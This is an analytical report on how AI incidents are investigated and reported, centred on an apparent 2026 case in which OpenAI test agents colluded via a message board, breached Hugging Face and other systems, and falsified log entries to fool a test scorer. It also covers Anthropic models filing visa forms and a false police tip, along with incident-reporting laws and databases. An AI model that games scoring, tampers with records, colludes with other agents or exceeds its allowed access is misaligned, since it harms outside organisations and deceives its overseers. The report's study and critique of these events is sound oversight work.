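The responders on 27 June knew about a message board, but the leaders dealing with the outage eight days later did not. OpenAI's report focuses on technical lessons and leaves the handling of such warnings to a separate review, which was still under way in August.

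In early July OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used but did not correct their tendency to look for another, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The outage may have looked like an ordinary security fault at the time, and the connection is easier to see in hindsight. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" done so.

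OpenAI already used software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many training runs, but did not run it on these tests.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

Soon after the disclosure, AI executives demanded more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and that the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board was overseeing the review. One adviser, the security firm CrowdStrike, helped check the main findings. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, so the work probably served the company's legal interests as well as safety.

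OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, for a separate analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The three organisations agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

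OpenAI set the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the warning signs of May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The investigators had seven questions to answer, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The terms excluded:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
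- how far the agents had compromised its security;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- how the behaviour arose in training;
- OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also cut some background on how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

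METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Transport boards also depend on companies' expertise, but they do not let a company set the scope or edit the result.

### Using AI to read the records

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. The three investigators could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model.

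Wijk and colleagues found that these assistants made mistakes that people would probably have avoided. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They were less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident, but they thought they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

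The transcripts were also imperfect evidence because agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of them while experimenting with ways to hide cheating from the test's scoring system. All the falsified entries found were small and obvious. The investigators saw no sign of more extensive tampering but could not rule it out, because successful tampering might leave no trace. Future investigators would need logs stored where agents cannot reach them.

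The outside inquiry's findings help to test OpenAI's account. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, often after recognising that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scoring system. The difference affects the remedy, since keeping the answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

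The two accounts agree that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues explain that many tasks unintentionally had no legitimate solution. Agents that could not solve a task legitimately had a reason to spend days searching for another way.

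### Whether the access was a good precedent

METR and Redwood wrote that their investigation "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still running, made staff available and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. When the team complained that the records it had been given were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more. The first visits had covered about 285 transcripts, and the last added a set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. This is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to let the researchers find out more than they would have in the two days originally planned.

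A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the report, objected to the "extremely restrictive terms" and accused OpenAI of taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, and suggested that lawmakers consider requiring this for incidents above a set severity if companies would not agree to it.

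The report contains the best evidence for this objection. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions, and admitting the pressure makes their account more credible, but readers cannot tell which sentences it changed.

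A board with legal powers would not have this problem, because companies could not refuse it access. Until such a board exists, an outside team that insists on full independence may get no access. METR is therefore right that a limited inquiry was better than none, and OpenAI's openness about the transcripts is worth copying. But the terms of the inquiry are a poor model, because another company could offer two days and a narrower set of questions and still call the result independent.

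### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI acted before it had finished investigating, whereas transport boards often wait years for less expensive changes. By the end of July OpenAI had restricted access to the main model and stopped all work on it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in mid-August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Many research projects remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* adds that the company used the pause to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks and extend monitoring.

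The longer-term commitments come from the technical report and the summary:

| Commitment | Stage in August 2026 | Measure or limit given |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict research systems' access to the internet | Under way | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, apart from stored copies of web pages where necessary |
| Isolate risky code | Required for high-risk code | Two separate layers of network isolation |
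| Test defences continuously using AI | First assessments under way | None |
| Monitor models' written reasoning | Required for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes |
| Pause suspicious activity | Staff expected to comply | After the most severe alerts, pause unless staff can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes |
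| Build tools to stop tests across the company | In development | None |
| Train models to stop safely and distrust unauthorised instructions | Expanding | Thresholds for intervention, without published values |
| Clarify who must respond to an incident and who can stop or restart work | In development | None |
| Hold back the largest planned training run | On hold | Until smaller runs provide more evidence about safeguards and behaviour |

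The plan gives no completion dates and names no individual responsible for any of these changes. OpenAI investigated itself and wrote the recommendations for itself. An internal group of safety leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the work, and CrowdStrike helped to identify improvements, but the plan does not commit OpenAI to an outside check that the changes are finished or effective.

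Some of the commitments are also easier to check than others. An auditor with access to the alert logs could measure how often staff met the 30-minute limit. "Expanding" alignment training has no obvious end point, so OpenAI could report progress on it indefinitely. Under the NTSB's definitions, most of these commitments would probably stay open with an acceptable response, the status for action that is planned but not yet complete.

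OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same behaviour is weak evidence that the system would recognise a different kind of attack.

At the end of September, OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the relevant research environments and replaced it with stored web content. It also said its monitors would have caught the agents that breached Australian government websites (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). This second case somewhat strengthens the claim about monitoring, but the company was again testing itself on an incident it already knew about.

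The same article reports that OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that it purposely deceived users. The company's tests had therefore caught a serious problem that its alignment training had not prevented.

### The late notice to Australia

OpenAI found the Australian breaches by looking back through billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened at Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare:

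| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
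| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had recorded it. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing. The government was slow too, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

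OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had waited so it could give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could have warned the portal's owner without a complete explanation. The vulnerability was still there when Services Australia checked in September, so someone with worse intentions could have used it in the meantime. Aviation boards can issue urgent recommendations before they know the full cause because a hazard can do harm while they investigate.

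OpenAI had shown in July that it could move faster, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion. But Hugging Face had already made that attack public by then, whereas in Australia nobody outside the company knew there was anything to ask about.

OpenAI's apology named four affected agencies and came with a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agencies were Services Australia, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI said the institute's case had not met its criterion for disclosure because the agent's activity seemed consistent with public access. According to the tabled documents, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from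 the institute before turning to Medicare. A safety board would have reason to treat that failed attempt as a near miss, but here OpenAI set and applied the disclosure threshold for its own agent.

Four days after the apology, OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The hearing let elected politicians question the company in public, which the American inquiry had not done.

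When OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. The terms of the outside inquiry excluded the question of whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. An investigator free to pursue that question might have learned about the Medicare breach before the Australian government did.

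### The deeper inquiries METR wants

METR published its ideas for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants AI companies to track incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These cases are of very different kinds, and their number doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. They do suggest that a company could compare incidents instead of explaining each one separately.

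METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then repeat a situation with one detail changed, such as adding an explicit instruction to stop if the task is impossible, to see whether the agents behave differently, and could test whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transport investigators run similar tests on equipment, as the AAIB did with manufacturers' help after the Heathrow fire.

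At OpenAI, the outside team could do neither with the main model, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also made the most important piece of evidence unavailable.

OpenAI believes the agents learned to communicate without permission partly because it had trained them to collaborate on other tasks. It found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. One of its researchers separately told the outside team that agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. Wijk and colleagues reported this suggestion but could not investigate it, because the terms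 of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigator could still test the explanation if the company or a law allowed it.

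## What AI incident laws and databases collect, and what happens afterwards

OpenAI published two reports on the Hugging Face break-in, but probably no law required the company to report the incident to an authority. Investigators can choose only from incidents they know about, so reporting rules determine much of what they can investigate. The main reporting rules for frontier developers are in the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

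### Two duties in the European Union

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

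Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition rests mainly on harm that has already happened and does not include near misses.

The Act uses the definition in two duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. The provider must then investigate, and the national authority that receives the report has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as a recall. However, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 is therefore unlikely to produce many reports before then.

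Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies and covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act does not specify a number of days.

The AI Office does not have to take any enforcement step when it receives a report, as Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches of the Act and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover. But the EU does not require an outside investigation of the incident or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI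 governance research organisation.

### Was Hugging Face a serious incident?

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the break-in, because nobody was hurt, critical infrastructure kept working and no property was seriously damaged. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

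The Act also exempts research, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who say the incident could still count as a failure to assess risks during that research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such a failure.

Because the threshold is so unclear, developers largely decide for themselves what to report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website in May 2026. OpenAI filed an incident report, although Hennis finds it hard to fit a dormant wiki full of agents' messages into any of the four kinds of harm. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé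 un incident de sécurité*, 2026) that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another recent incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. A count of formal reports would include the wiki but not RubyGems, and neither the Commission nor OpenAI has published a test that would explain why one was reported and the other was not.

Developers risk less by reporting a doubtful case than it might seem, which is one reason to report it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The code's requirements on near misses also go further than the Act's. Hennis found three places where the code requires developers to take near misses into account, for example when they reassess their safety frameworks. Developers who sign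 the code should therefore have internal records of near misses, but they do not have to send each one to the AI Office.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests to Anthropic followed an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

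Fischer and Presta call the AI Office's action an investigation, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. These would examine whether the companies broke the law. They could reveal a lot about causes, but unlike in a safety investigation, the companies would be answering questions from the body that could fine them.

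### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
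2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. This fits the law's wording, because the first and third categories require death or injury, and nobody died or was injured when OpenAI lost control of its agents. The second category involves a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

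The fourth category comes closest because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, and some had falsified their own records. A developer would still have to accept that this subverted its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It would have to make that difficult judgement within 15 days, and it has an interest in the answer.

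New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. An earlier version required reporting only for incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, so the Hugging Face incident would probably fall outside it too. Illinois's SB 315 has the same start date and deadline, and essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met that definition so far.

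The table sets out how each rule would treat the incident and what follows a report.

| Rule | Deadline | Status, December 2026 | Did it cover Hugging Face? | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Almost certainly not, as the agents were in a research test | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
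| EU, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the EU | No set step; it may investigate and fine |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | In force | No, according to state officials | Review reports and, from 2027, publish a yearly anonymised summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Probably not, as it uses California's definition | No independent investigation required |

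California's yearly summary could show whether certain kinds of incident are becoming more common. But because it will be anonymous, outsiders may not be able to tell which developer had an incident or whether that developer has fixed the problem. GovAI recommends that lawmakers require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and make developers plan their fixes. It also recommends follow-up to make sure the fixes happen.

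### Anthropic's disclosures

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has escaped. In October 2026 the White House began asking for such reports, after Anthropic disclosed several actions its models had taken without being told to.

In one test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

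In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent a false tip through the Philadelphia police's form, posing as a possible witness. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, buying anything or sending destructive material, but its instructions did not forbid filling in forms, according to a company report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and did not pass it to investigators.

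Anthropic also described models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a substantial precaution, but Anthropic will decide for itself when the monitoring is good enough.

Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report a fake murder tip that its AI model had sent them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have saved a few days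 at most.

OpenAI had recorded its breach of the Australian Medicare portal at least 29 days before it emailed the government, so a 15-day reporting limit could have halved the wait. But to shorten delays like the one in Philadelphia, a rule would also have to require developers to look for incidents.

Developers need a way for outsiders to reach the right staff, because automated monitors will not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Public disclosure can be slow. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google took nearly two months to say so publicly, after a newspaper asked for comment.

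### The federal response in October

The White House announced a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. After Anthropic's disclosures, it said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

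The task force used the word "must", but Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required such reports. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord that committed them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord is a promise, and an investigator would still need legal powers to obtain records from a company that broke it.

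The day after the task force met, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", or SI, as the administration's name for advanced AI. It defines two kinds of event:

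- **SI control incident:** one or more agents take significant actions, without instruction, that compromise limits the operator has set on their task or measures that keep them under human oversight.
- **SI control near-miss:** an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The limits can be explicit or implicit. If an attacker has tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

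The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits this definition. The events of 27 June would also fit, when OpenAI's staff found agents using a message board and reaching other parts of the company's network. If OpenAI had treated that as an incident worth reporting, outsiders might have heard about the problem two weeks before the break-in. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The false police tip is less certain, because Anthropic had not forbidden the use of forms. But a company could reasonably say that an implicit limit covered lying to the police.

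The federal agencies have written a much better filter for choosing which incidents to investigate than the EU or the states have, but companies can ignore it. The practices ask each company to set its own criteria for what counts as "significant" and its own severity scores, so two companies could score the same event differently. The agencies list severity scoring among the areas that need more work.

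The ten practices in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The paper's summary lists collecting and keeping evidence, strengthening containment before restarting agents, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that companies should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse root causes and write reports on what happened. Several of these practices address weaknesses that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

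The NSA (2026) "strongly encourages" organisations to adopt the practices, which is about as far as voluntary guidance can go. It is less clear what the government will do with the reports. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), an early November bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed information sharing and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

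Hoefer also identifies a problem for any reporting system, which is that a candid report can give prosecutors and people suing the company the evidence they want by showing what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Aviation partly deals with this by restricting the release of witness statements and recordings. GovAI suggests a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements that would give companies some protection if they report early and honestly. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could use a prompt report to escape the consequences of serious negligence.

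### How the databases choose

Public databases have no legal threshold, so they can include a false tip or a visa application that no state law would cover. But they depend on somebody making the incident public. A tip that the police had already marked as spam would probably never have appeared in a database if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors review them. Almost all its material comes from English-language news reports, according to Richards and colleagues, and only a very small share of the incidents in the news reaches the database. Journalists tend to cover surprising or controversial events. A slow or familiar harm, such as a hiring system that quietly rejects good candidates, gets much less coverage unless someone investigates it.

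A few people also strongly influence what the database contains. Most contributors have submitted a single report, while a handful, including current and former editors, have submitted hundreds. Seven incidents in the data concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this focus could reflect the interests of the small team that submitted many of the reports.

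The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58 in the March 2025 data, is no better a measure of its importance. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database also has a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The leaderboard probably widens coverage, but it gives people more reason to add incidents that are easy to find.

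The OECD's monitor searches news from outlets the OECD considers reputable, so it depends less on individual contributors than the AI Incident Database does. But both collections may over-represent incidents involving well-known companies, because they rely on journalists. In the AI Incident Database, 35% of incidents involved one of 16 large technology companies as developer or deployer. Those companies have huge numbers of users and could well account for a large share of the harm, but journalists are also more likely to write about Tesla than about a little-known supplier.

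Investigators can use the databases to find cases and spot recurring types of failure, but the databases are less useful for incidents inside AI companies. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent escapes only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into.

### What companies do after an incident

Richards and colleagues also studied what happened after incidents became public. Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer responds to an incident. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with such a tag.

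Only five of the 163 tagged reports (3%) met the database's own definition of an official response, which requires the organisation to acknowledge the incident directly and on its own initiative. Many of the rest recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers. Others quoted a company that had answered a journalist, often by blaming a customer or supplier.

Even these five had little substance. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn and improve but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently, so a safety board could not close a recommendation on that evidence.

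One might expect more responses when it is obvious which company is responsible. The figures show the opposite:

| Who developed and deployed the system | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| One known organisation did both | About 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows who did either | 9.4% | 29% |

Four-fifths of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes. In one, students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of female classmates. The database holds 21 tagged responses to that case, including parents' demands and reactions from the school, the police and politicians. The table therefore shows that people demanded action from schools and lawmakers when they could not find the person responsible, not that anonymous offenders are more accountable than large companies.

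Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that a company's response depends on who was harmed. Microsoft opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation, but it responded with a blog post to the Tay incident, which harmed users. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and both come from a collection that the researchers say is unrepresentative. A missing tag also does not prove that a company did nothing, because it may have fixed the fault without telling anyone.

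In September 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those, 40% (about a third of everyone surveyed) said their organisation had changed its AI governance policy or framework in response (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*).

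These figures suggest that large companies have many more incidents than the databases contain. But the survey defined incidents broadly, counting data exposure and poor automated decisions as well as failures by agents. The executives described their own organisations, nobody audited their answers, and IBM sells services that help companies govern AI. Nordqvist points out that a company that left its policy alone may still have retrained its staff or changed its software. It is also possible that a company rewrote its policy but left the faulty system running.

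## Failures that recur across the cases, and where AI differs

Companies' weak responses to AI incidents have many parallels in transport. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Why someone investigated | What the investigators wanted | Who tracked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US train collisions, from 1969 | Fatal collisions | Automatic systems that stop trains | NTSB, later also the rail regulator | Complete in 2020, 50 years after the first request |
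| Tesla crash at Williston, 2016 | First fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated | Limits on where the systems work, and better checks on drivers | NTSB | Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, but all six carmakers' files on driver checks were open in March 2026 |
| Uber test car in Tempe, 2018 | First pedestrian death in a self-driving car crash | Safety management at Uber, and compulsory safety assessments for all testers | NTSB | Uber agreed to sell the business, and assessments stayed voluntary |
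| Salisbury train collision, 2021 | Collision between passenger trains | A fresh look at guidance on automatic braking | Britain's rail regulator | Network Rail declined to apply the guidance, and the regulator closed the file |
| Microsoft email intrusion, 2023 | Major cyber incident | 25 changes by companies and government | No public register | Microsoft said it was acting on the 16 that applied to it |
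| Washington midair collision, 2025 | 67 deaths | Two urgent changes, then fifty more | NTSB | The FAA removed part of the helicopter route after 44 days, but 11 of its 33 later responses were unacceptable |
| Waymo cars and school buses, 2025–26 | Repeated near misses in one city | Nothing yet | NHTSA, which is checking Waymo's recall | Most incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update |
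| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI decided to, after the intrusion became public | Changes that OpenAI set for itself | OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board | Some changes in place, by OpenAI's own account |

### What keeps going wrong

Most of these cases drew attention because something had gone badly wrong, so they cannot show how often recommendations fail. But the same failures appear in very different organisations:

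- Deaths or publicity decide which cases get attention. In 2006 the NTSB's highway office reserved its top tier for crashes with at least five deaths.
- Nobody groups near misses. Airliners and helicopters came very close to each other 85 times near Washington before the collision, and no one investigated the route.
- Recipients can refuse or stay silent. Tesla had not answered the NTSB after 881 days.
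- Boards close files on the strength of a promise or a document. The NTSB closed three seaplane recommendations without mentioning any check that mechanics were following the new manual.
- Deadlines slip. Congress gave railroads three more years to install positive train control, and many later got another two.
- Tracking ends when the board does. The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members seven months after Microsoft promised to act on its report.
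- The company under investigation sets the scope. OpenAI excluded its own safeguards from the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

Two of these are less clear-cut than they look. The railroads' extensions partly corrected an unrealistic deadline.

It is also normal for a company to investigate itself. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) points out that airlines and hospitals each year conduct hundreds or thousands of their own investigations, mostly into minor incidents and near misses. National boards handle the major accidents. AI companies will probably have to do most of the routine investigations too. The problem at OpenAI was that nobody outside the company had the power to ask questions it had not approved.

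### What research adds to the list

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, divided the process into eleven steps, from reporting an incident to evaluating the changes. They asked Dutch safety professionals which step was the main bottleneck in their organisation. Of the 303 whose answers they analysed, 20% chose evaluation and 19% chose reporting.

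The respondents also rated how well their organisations performed each step. The researchers grouped the steps into four stages and multiplied the results to estimate how much of what an organisation could learn survives to the end:

| Stage | Respondents who said it worked well | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analysing | 65% | 65% |
| Planning changes | 60% | 39% |
| Making the changes | 51% | 20% |
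| Evaluating them | 38% | 8% |

The 8% is a rough illustration. The multiplication assumes that an organisation which investigates well is no more likely than others to evaluate well. If the same organisations did well at all four stages, the figure could be as high as 38%. The ratings are also the opinions of safety staff, who often do some of this work themselves.

The researchers' visits to three companies also support the finding that evaluation is weak. They found no example of anyone testing whether a change had prevented further incidents. Survey respondents also said that evaluations often checked only whether someone had carried out the action. Similarly, the boards tend to close files on the basis of paperwork.

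The list of seven failures should also include failure to report. For example, nobody reported some fatal railroad accidents to the NTSB.

Reporting a near miss may not be enough either. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. Most of the encounters near Washington gave no such warning, since each could look like routine visual separation.

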